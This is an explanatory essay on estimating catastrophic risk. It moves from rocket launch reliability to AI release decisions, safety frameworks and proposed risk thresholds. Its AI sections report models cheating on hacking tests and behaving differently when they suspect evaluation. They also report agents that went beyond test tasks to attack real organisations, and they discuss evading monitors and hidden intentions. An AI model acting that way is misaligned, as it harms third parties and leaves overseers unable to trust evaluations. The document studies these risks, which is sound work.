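Both Vulcan flights still delivered their payloads because the main engines steered against the uneven thrust. Shortly before Artemis II launched, a ULA official said in Spaceflight Now's *ULA confirms successful solid rocket booster test as Vulcan anomaly investigation continues* (2026) that the rocket had stayed "well within" its limits. The Space Force had nevertheless paused its own Vulcan launches until ULA could solve the problem. The 2005 estimate for the fifth flight depends heavily on how an analyst counts the two events.

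| How the two nozzle losses count | Failures in four flights | Estimate for the fifth flight |
|---|---|---|
| As successes | 0 | 0.17 |
| As half a failure each | 1 | 0.32 |
| As failures | 2 | 0.50 |

The FAA's draft would probably support the highest figure, because it generally counts an unplanned event that produces hazardous debris as a failure, even if the satellite reaches its orbit. It also counts any anomaly that would have caused a failure on a different mission, such as weak thrust that did no harm only because the payload was light.

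The fifth flight failed on 15 November 2026, losing 40 Amazon satellites. It was the first mission ULA had ever lost, according to Aviation Week's *ULA's Vulcan Rocket Is Grounded For Third Time*. The failure favours the estimate of 0.50 over 0.17 by about 3 to 1, but it doesn't show that the boosters caused it. Smith (2026), in *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails*, puts the anomaly about ten minutes into the flight, long after the boosters normally drop away.

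Shuttle managers recorded flights with near misses as successes. Hot gas eroded booster seals on several flights before Challenger, and foam struck the shuttle on many flights before Columbia. As the shuttle kept returning safely, people came to treat the damage as something it could survive.

A simple example shows how much information this discards. Suppose a seal has either a sound design, which erodes on 1% of flights and never fails, or a flawed one, which erodes harmlessly on 22% of flights and destroys the vehicle on 3%. After ten safe flights, three of them with erosion, the evidence depends on what the analyst counts:

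Safe flights only: 1 / 0.97^10 ≈ 1.4 to 1 in favour of the sound design

Erosion as well: (0.22/0.01)^3 × (0.75/0.99)^7 ≈ 1,500 to 1 in favour of the flawed design

Some near misses are reassuring because a safeguard worked as designed, as when a rocket with a spare engine loses one and still reaches orbit. The erosion of the shuttle's seals was not reassuring, because nobody had designed them to erode. Vulcan's two flights are a mixed case, since its steering compensated well for a booster failure that should not have happened.

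Even the Falcon 9's failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. On 2 February 2026, a Falcon 9 released its 25 satellites normally, but its upper stage did not relight for its planned descent and fell back to Earth uncontrolled. The FAA cleared the rocket to fly again after four days. Wall, in *SpaceX's next astronaut launch for NASA is officially on for Feb. 13*, calls the incident the fourth upper-stage problem in 19 months. The rocket flew about 240 times in that period, so if all four count as failures, the rate is about 1.7%, more than ten times the rate of failed missions. Under the FAA's check, an analyst who had predicted 0.5% would have to reconsider the method, because the four problems came an average of 80 flights apart, below the limit of 133.

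### Checking a forecaster

A forecast of 1% for a single launch cannot be checked, because the launch will probably succeed whether the true figure is 0.1% or 5%. Over many launches, the forecast probabilities should add up to roughly the number of failures. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 launches a 20% chance of failure, 30 launches 5% and 50 launches 1%. The expected total is:

20 × 0.20 + 30 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.01 = 6

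A total of two to ten failures would be unsurprising. Forecast errors in different groups can cancel out in the total, so each group needs its own check. The safest group is the hardest to test. Two failures in its 50 launches would be four times the forecast rate, but two or more would happen 9% of the time even if the forecast of 1% were right. It takes about 300 launches to reliably distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% rate.

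Someone who gave every launch the average failure rate of 6% would also predict the right total, but would not identify the more dangerous rockets. A logarithmic score addresses this by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the forecaster gave to the outcomes that occurred. A score closer to zero is better. The table shows scores for forecasts of the shuttle's first 25 flights, 24 successes followed by the loss of Challenger.

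| Forecast risk per flight | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | −4.83 |
| 1 in 100 | −4.85 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −11.51 |

As with the simple count of losses, 25 flights can rule out only the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. Forecasts of more frequent events, such as engine shutdowns or damaged seals, would be testable after fewer flights.

To allow a fair check, forecasters must commit to their numbers and a definition of failure before each launch, and they must include rockets that companies later abandoned. If engineers respond to a forecast 20% chance of failure by finding and fixing a fault, and the launch then succeeds, the forecaster looks too pessimistic. The forecaster should therefore issue a new number after the fix and keep both. Launches that share an engine or a builder are also not fully independent, since one hidden fault can make several forecasts wrong.

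### What too much skepticism costs

Overestimating risk also does harm. Because the FAA limits expected casualties, a failure probability estimate that stays at 5% for too long can keep a reliable rocket off routes it could fly safely.

Everett and Dezfuli's average estimate reaches the reliability implied by NASA's crew limit at flight 129. If NASA had waited until then, astronauts would have first flown on Dragon in late 2021 instead of May 2020. NASA would have had to keep buying seats on Russia's Soyuz, whose rocket had failed during a crewed launch in 2018, though the escape system saved the crew. A forecast for the Falcon 9 alone cannot show whether waiting would have made astronauts safer, because that depends on how safe Dragon was compared with Soyuz.

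Estimates from methods that always assume the worst case can be especially slow to recover after a failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* shows that if an assessor states too few beliefs about a program's failure rate, then under the worst-case prior a single failure is very strong evidence that the program almost never works. If the assessor states beliefs about more ranges of the failure rate, later successes count as evidence again.

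A skeptical prior should be weak enough for evidence to change the estimate. If one analyst starts at 10% with a weight of ten flights, 334 flights without a failure bring the estimate down to 0.3%. If another starts at 10% with a weight of 1,000 flights, the same record brings it down only to 7.5%. Both analysts would have seemed equally cautious before the first launch, so anyone who proposes a skeptical prior should also say how many flights without a failure it would take to halve the estimate.

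## Estimating the risk of a new AI model before release

Hundreds of flights eventually provided enough data to correct the forecast for the Falcon 9, because one Falcon 9 is much like the next. AI companies replace their best models every few months, and the new model can often do things that no earlier one could. People estimating its risk have a long record to consult, but most of it comes from weaker models.

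### Failure and first use for an AI model

This section is about large language models, which write text and code and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. A person can misuse a model, for example to break into a company's network. While working on a task, a model can also do something harmful that nobody asked for. Researchers call a model misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of its developers or users.

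Criminals attacked networks long before AI, so a useful definition of failure counts only harm that would not have happened without the model. The definition should also specify an amount of harm and a period, such as at least $1 billion of extra damage within a year of release. Even tiny failure rates matter when a model is heavily used. If people hold a billion conversations a day with a model and one in 100 billion leads to a serious attack, there will be an attack every 100 days on average. By the rule of three, it would take 300 billion test conversations without a serious attack to show that the rate was no higher.

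First use can happen in stages, and each stage exposes more people.

| Stage | Who is exposed | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The company, and anyone its agents can reach online | Yes, by switching the model off |
| Limited access | Also the chosen customers and the people they deal with | Mostly, by ending their access |
| General release | Also anyone whom any user might harm | Partly, since users keep whatever they have already made |
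| Open weights | The same people, but users can remove the safeguards | No, because copies remain |

Until a company publishes a model's weights, it can start by giving the model to a small group of people, much as drug developers do with a new drug. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had taken an unreleased model offline after internal use revealed serious misbehaviour, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. In April its rival Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview only to cybersecurity firms, so they could repair important software before wider access, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*. Two months later Anthropic released a model of similar ability to the public, but with safeguards. About 5% of ordinary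 queries triggered them, according to his *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

A test can also do harm, so deciding to test a capable agent with live internet access is already a first-use decision. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked another company's systems. Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the challenge and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

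### Candidate reference classes

Earlier models are the obvious reference class for a new one. Suppose companies have released 300 models and none has caused a catastrophe. The rule of three would put the risk of the next release below 1%, but only if the next model resembled the others. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model to date and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. Both can be true, because a model that misbehaves less often can still be more dangerous if more of its lapses do serious harm. If an old model misbehaves on 1 task in 1,000, and 1 lapse in 100,000 does serious harm, it does serious harm on 1 task in 100 million. A new model might misbehave only a third as often but have more powerful tools and less supervision, so that 1 lapse in 10,000 does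 serious harm. It would then do serious harm on 1 task in 30 million, more than three times as often as the old model.

Other software has a longer record than AI models, but ordinary programs do not look for ways around restrictions. Computer worms, which copy themselves from one machine to another, are a better comparison for misuse. The NotPetya worm of 2017 is usually estimated to have caused about $10 billion of damage. Cases like this help an analyst judge how much damage a skilled attack can do, but not how often a model would enable one.

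Recorded attacks give a frequency only for events smaller than a catastrophe. A catastrophic attack on the American power grid would cause about 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid so far, according to research published by GovAI, a British research organisation. Suppose an attack the size of the worst on record happens once in ten years. If attacks become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, a catastrophic one happens once in 100,000 years. If they become only three times rarer, it happens about once in 800 years. No recorded attack is large enough to establish which rate is right, and AI could change the pattern by giving small groups abilities that only governments had before.

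People who already have dangerous knowledge form another class. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. This is good evidence that few people with the ability to carry out an attack want to do so, but it is less reassuring if a model gives many more people that ability. Suppose 500,000 trained people have produced one attack in 25 years. If ten million others gained the same ability and were no more inclined to use it, there would be an attack about every 15 months. They might well be more inclined, since long scientific training probably screens out some unstable people.

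### When the next model is different

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat the simulation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. In December 2026, AISI reported that two later models had succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

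If the older model made 12 attempts, all of which failed, the 95% upper limit on its chance of success would be 22%. Applying that limit to GPT-6 Astra would have given it a chance of less than 1 in 10 million of succeeding 11 times in a row. The arithmetic is correct, but the older model's results were a poor basis for the estimate because the two models did not belong in the same class.

Long attacks can produce such jumps even when a model improves gradually, because every step has to work. AISI's easier network test has 32 steps. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time, with no second tries, would complete the whole attack about once in 1,300 attempts. At 98% per step, it would do so about half the time. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that the next best model at the time completed an average of 16 of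 the 32 steps. An analyst who counted only finished attacks would have recorded zero for that second model.

Tests with several levels of difficulty give more warning. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems, compared the same two generations of OpenAI models on attacks against real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest category.

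Analysts can also estimate a new model's capabilities by extrapolating from earlier models. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, task length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. As a skeptical prior, analysts could assume that a new model improves on the last one by as much as the largest recent jump, until graded tests show otherwise.

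### Capability tests

A capability test measures what a model can do under set conditions. Success is usually stronger evidence than failure, because a model that fails might succeed with better tools, a larger budget or a person guiding it. Often, the strongest conclusion such tests can support is that a capability cannot be ruled out. In August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's highest capability threshold for cyberattacks.

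Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. AISI found that all five models it checked sometimes cheated on its hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In the Zero Energy test, a setup error gave the Astra models a better starting position than AISI intended.

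Even an accurate test result is only part of a risk estimate. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections, and that nobody was defending the network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against concluding that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

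A model's safeguards matter less once the weights of a similarly capable model are public. In 2025, open-weight models lagged 6 to 10 months behind closed models on cyber tasks, and AISI has found that the gap has since narrowed. The cyber security centre now puts the lag at 4 to 6 months and expects open-weight models with Astra's abilities during 2027. A company that keeps its own weights private can delay the risk from those abilities but not prevent it.

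### Trials with people

To measure how much a model helps someone do harm, researchers can give it to some volunteers and not to others. Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Of the 77 novices with AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) of the 76 who had only the internet.

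Because these numbers are so small, the 95% confidence interval for the models' effect on the completion rate runs from a decrease of about 10 percentage points to an increase of about 7. The novices with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though the differences could have been due to chance. The result suggests that those models did not have a large effect, which is reassuring, but companies had replaced them before the paper came out.

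Hacking trials are quicker to run than laboratory work, but a proper one still takes months, so it too will nearly always test an older model than the one awaiting release. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial with 157 participants, commissioned by AISI, that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, before the first models to beat AISI's simulated networks appeared.

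### Chaining the steps from misuse to harm

A quantitative risk model tries to connect a test score with harm in the world, much as an event tree follows a fault to its consequences. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models for different kinds of cyberattack. Each has the form:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

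They first estimated each factor without AI, from past attacks and expert review. Then they asked how it would change for a given score on two hacking benchmarks. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of the time increased the expected harm, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. Small changes add up quickly in such a model. If AI raised all four factors by half, expected harm would rise about fivefold:

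1.5^4 ≈ 5.1

Errors multiply as well. If each factor could be three times too high or too low, and the errors were unrelated, the total could be about nine times too high or too low. Nine experts estimated the factors for one scenario, and they disagreed far more about the number of attackers, attempts and damage than about the chance of success. They also disagreed more when the benchmark task was harder. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models in place of experts, whose estimates of AI's effect were often lower. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and offer them as a way for experts to find out where they disagree.

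Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, produced a single figure for a biological attack. He considered AI that raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. In that case, according to GovAI, the yearly chance that a lone terrorist would cause an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. If the 10,000 deaths come from the added half a percentage point, the average epidemic would kill about 2 million people:

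10,000 / 0.005 = 2,000,000

Hong and colleagues' upper limit of 7 points is below the 10 points in Righetti's scenario, which suggests that mid-2025 models did not help that much. But the volunteers and tasks were different, and later models are stronger.

Righetti's result also cannot be tested against experience soon. If the annual probability of such an epidemic is 0.6%, there is a 94% chance of ten years without one, compared with 99% if it is 0.1%. Ten years without one would therefore favour the lower figure by only about 1.05 to 1. The model is more useful for finding which assumption matters most and for working out how large an effect a laboratory trial must be able to detect.

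### What experts expect

Every risk model of this kind depends on expert judgment for the steps without data. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published in July 2026, reports a survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters about worms in 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion that year roughly tripled when they assumed that widely available AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite-level exploits, the programs that take advantage of software flaws. GovAI ran the survey in 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview existed, so respondents were judging a hypothetical ability.

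Estimates of the most extreme harm differ much more. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports what AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, told the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022 about risks up to 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop the methods behind today's models, gave his range in December 2024. The last column of the table spreads each estimate evenly over its period to make the figures easier to compare, although nobody expects the risk to be constant.

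| Who and when | Outcome and period | Estimate | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) | 1 in 20,000 |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) | 1 in 2,600 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent loss of human power from AI, within 100 years | 5% (median) | 1 in 2,000 |
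| Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction from AI within 30 years | 10% to 20% | 1 in 285 to 1 in 135 |

The highest yearly figure is about 150 times the lowest. The two groups in the 2022 exercise exchanged arguments for months but barely moved closer together, so missing facts on one side don't fully explain the gap. AI experts know the technology better, but people who worry about AI may be more likely to study it. Superforecasters have good records on questions that resolve within a year or two, but that is little help with a question about 2100. These estimates also predate the jumps in AI ability during 2026.

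None of these figures applies to a single release. Dividing 5% evenly among 1,000 releases would give each a risk of 1 in 20,000, but nearly all the risk would come from a few of the most capable models. The surveys are more useful as evidence that specialists take the possibility seriously than as a basis for deciding whether to release a particular model.

### Structured arguments for safety

Developers increasingly combine their evidence in a safety case, as Waymo does for its software. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, bases its case on what a model cannot do. The researchers tested whether Gemini models could work out their own circumstances and find ways around oversight. They argue that a model that fails these tests is very unlikely to be able to work secretly against its developer. This argument is reasonable for a weak model,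 but it no longer applies once a model passes.

A stronger model needs other support. In November 2026 OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, access to test four claims, which Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, demanding tests do not provoke subversion, models have not attempted it during internal use, and their reasoning would reveal it. The claims partly support one another, since tests might catch problems introduced in training. However, a model that hid its intentions well could pass the tests, leave no trace in the records of internal use and keep its reasoning innocent-looking, so the last three checks could all fail together.

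In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object more broadly that many AI safety cases rest on the developer having looked for problems after building the model and found none. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because of decisions made throughout its design, and testing is only one step. Similarly, testing alone could never have supported the claims made for aircraft software. AI developers, however, have less design evidence. Engineers can explain why an engine part has a certain thickness, but a model learns its behaviour from data, and nobody can yet trace most of that behaviour to particular decisions.

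There is also no agreed method for combining all this. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that there is little stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so quickly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safeguards, ways the model might do harm, capability tests and outside testing. It also has a section on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them.

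### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a valve, an AI model may behave differently when it suspects that it is being tested. In one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A model that considers this possibility may not believe it, and may behave the same even if it does. But if a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96% of 1,000 clean runs, only the other 40 runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour in real use, where it rarely suspects a test, is then about 7.5% instead of 0.3%.

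Some recent evidence suggests that this concern is justified. In a test that tempts models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when researchers added a line saying that the task measured behaviour. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), who ran the comparison, calls it very tentative.

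Anthropic examined the closely related Mythos 5.2 and found signs that test awareness had influenced a real choice in 43% of its audit records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much test awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A model's awareness of being tested could make its results look better or worse than its behavior in real use. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. Models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and in 5% to 24% of real ones, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They respected warnings less often in the test than in real work, by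 10 to 37 percentage points. They succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, but in only 23% when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions.

An analyst therefore cannot correct the test result by adding a standard margin, because the result may be too high or too low. Comparisons between models are more reliable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on the test also tended to do better in real use. Like a probabilistic risk assessment of the shuttle, such a test can rank risks usefully even when the absolute figures are wrong. OpenAI also studies how models behave in real work and uses other AI agents to search for faults, but it warns that evidence about one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

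Bad behaviour in a test is still evidence of risk, even if the model thought nothing was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

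Monitoring a model after release offers some protection if the tests were misleading, but monitoring is also becoming harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

### Whether there is only one attempt

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that no amount of testing can make the first superhuman AI safe with present methods. In their view, developers train models without understanding what goals the models acquire. Developers can test an AI only while it is too weak to overpower humanity, so no test can reproduce the conditions that matter, in which the AI has that option. If its goals are wrong, nobody will then be able to correct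 them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe that engineers cannot retrieve, and conclude that the world should stop building more powerful AI.

Bayes' rule shows why a clean record might not help. Suppose a model is equally likely to be trustworthy or to behave well only until it can win. Both kinds pass every earlier test, so after any number of successes the probability that it is trustworthy is:

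(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

The main reply is that a flawed model would probably not hide its flaws perfectly until that moment. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, accepted in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that developers may have to get the decisive case right first time, but argued that they could still learn something relevant from earlier failures. Weaker models with similar flaws might misbehave too soon, or misjudge what they could get away with. Gradual deployment would then expose the flaws while people could still fix them. If each generation of flawed models had an independent 30% chance of revealing the flaw without a catastrophe, there would be an 83% chance of discovering it within five generations. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many intermediate models there will be and how well they could hide their flaws.

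Discovering a fault also helps only if developers deal with its cause. Mowshowitz, writing about the model that OpenAI took offline, thinks gradual development can work if it leads a company to the underlying problem, but that only patching each new symptom will lead to disaster later.

| What to observe | Favours gradual learning | Favours only one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | They still work in much more capable models | The same fault returns in a new form each time |
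| Forecasts | Tests before release predict behaviour afterwards | Surprises become larger |
| Oversight | Models behave the same whether or not they expect anyone to notice | Models behave worse when they expect to succeed unseen |
| Dangerous abilities | They appear partially over several generations | They go from absent to reliable in one generation |
| Response to incidents | Developers stop until they understand the cause | Similar incidents continue |

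The evidence from 2026 for gradual learning is mixed. In its favor, OpenAI withdrew a useful model, and AISI published a detailed account of its own incident within a week of finding it. But AISI ran its internet-connected tests only four days after OpenAI disclosed its July incident, according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*. Zero Energy also went from unbeaten to beaten every time in one generation, although Irregular's graded tests showed a less sudden change.

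Even consistently good results would leave some doubt, because they would all come from models too weak to take over. They would be much stronger evidence if developers had recorded their forecasts before each large jump in ability and the forecasts had proved right.

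## Which risks AI developers and governments accept

AI companies keep releasing stronger models while researchers still disagree about whether people will learn enough from one generation to make the next one safe. Each release means somebody has judged its risk acceptable. The largest developers publish their rules for making this judgment in safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they must do if a model has them. None of the three leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has set a maximum probability of harm.

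### What the frameworks require

The table summarises Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025.

| Company | What triggers safeguards | Standard for going ahead | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ability to help make known or new chemical and biological weapons, to commit sabotage in a high-stakes setting, or to automate research | An explanation of why the benefits justify the risks | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
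| OpenAI | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, or AI self-improvement | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and AI research | A safety case showing that the remaining risk is acceptable | Governance bodies inside the company |

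OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* classes a model as High if it could worsen existing routes to severe harm, and as Critical if it could open new ones. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI counts an outcome as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This sets how bad an outcome must be, but nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI would accept a 1 in 100 chance of it.

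Anthropic's policy contains more numbers, but they describe what a model can do. For example, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic assesses the remaining risk in reports published every three to six months, and it gives its main conclusions in words. In the August *Risk Report* (2026), it rates it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It cites four lines of evidence, two of which make such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely".

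Suppose "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, for someone who would otherwise consider the chance even. If the four lines of evidence are independent, their odds multiply:

1/9 × 1/9 × 3/7 × 3/7 ≈ 0.0023, or about 1 in 440

If they all depend on the same information, the combined chance is at least 10%. Some readers would call both figures "very unlikely", although 10% is 44 times the other.

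*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The scores cover only the written frameworks, and a company's actual behavior may be better or worse.

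### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The replacement, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do on its own from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. The company does not promise to follow the stricter measures alone, because it fears that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace of development.

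Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". A personal defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The old promise was therefore weaker than many people believed. But it gave outsiders a clear way to tell whether Anthropic had broken it, and the new policy gives them much less to check.

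### Why capabilities stand in for risk

Before release, a developer can measure whether a model finds software flaws, but not how many criminals will try to use it, how well their targets will defend themselves, or how much damage a successful attack will do. A capability threshold lets the developer act on the part of the risk it can test. The developer can also set the threshold before the model exists, when it has less reason to choose a lenient one.

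The weakness of capability thresholds is that two releases of the same model can cross the same threshold but carry very different risks. Suppose a model could help carry out a serious attack, one user in ten million would try, and safeguards stop 99% of attempts. With a billion users, 100 people try and one gets through. If the company gives the model only to 2,000 security specialists, who are as likely as other users to try, the chance that anyone gets through is about 1 in 500,000. Under the frameworks, developers account for this difference by judging whether the safeguards are adequate for the release, but to do that they still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

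### xAI's numerical criteria

xAI, now part of SpaceX, did publish numbers. Under its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. In that test, researchers find out what a model believes by asking it neutrally, then put it in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. They count a lie when the model contradicts its own belief.

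Anyone with the same questions and access to the model can check whether it meets these limits, which is a real advantage over "sufficiently minimize". But the first limit measures how often a model refuses, and the harm depends on what happens when it doesn't. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, a user who rephrases a question 14 times will probably succeed:

1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51

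Real attempts are not independent, and a company may ban the user before a fourteenth attempt. The answer rate also depends on which queries are in the test, and it counts a useless answer the same as one that solves a weapon-maker's hardest problem. A small test also leaves the true rate uncertain. A model that answers 4 of 100 restricted queries passes, but the 95% upper confidence limit on its answer rate is about 9%.

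xAI judged the risk of losing control of a model by how often the model lied in a test. The limit it set is very loose, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. The test may also be a poor measure of that risk. A model that lies when a user pressures it to may have no tendency to resist its developers, and a model that intended to resist them would have a good reason to be honest during the test.

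### Proposals for a limit on the probability of catastrophe

A risk threshold for AI would have to state both a harm and a probability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung made an early case for one in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable and use that level to help set their capability thresholds. They advised companies to still base release decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk were not yet reliable enough.

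Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Fifty people a year attempt such an attack, and without AI each has a 1 in 10 million chance of success. The highest acceptable chance per attempt is:

1/10,000 ÷ 50 = 1 in 500,000

A model could therefore make success 20 times as likely before the risk reached the limit. Experts would judge which test score corresponds to a twentyfold increase, and the company would set its capability threshold below that score to leave a margin. If a new model made success 100 times as likely, its safeguards would have to deny its help to at least 81% of the attackers to keep the risk within the limit.

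Later proposals build on this idea. In the scheme that Campos and colleagues published in 2025, which Stelling and colleagues used for their scoring, a company states its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. It then sets a required level of safeguard performance for each warning level in its tests, and pauses if the safeguards fall short. The same year, the physicist Max Tegmark urged companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a very powerful AI would escape human control. He named it after Arthur Compton, who reportedly set a limit on the chance of igniting the atmosphere. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed setting criteria and deciding when to accept a risk among the areas with open problems.

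Critics of numerical limits say nobody can estimate these probabilities. Every input in the biological example is a guess, and a company that wants to release its model can choose guesses that keep the risk under the limit. A precise figure can make a bad guess look scientific, as the shuttle managers' figure did.

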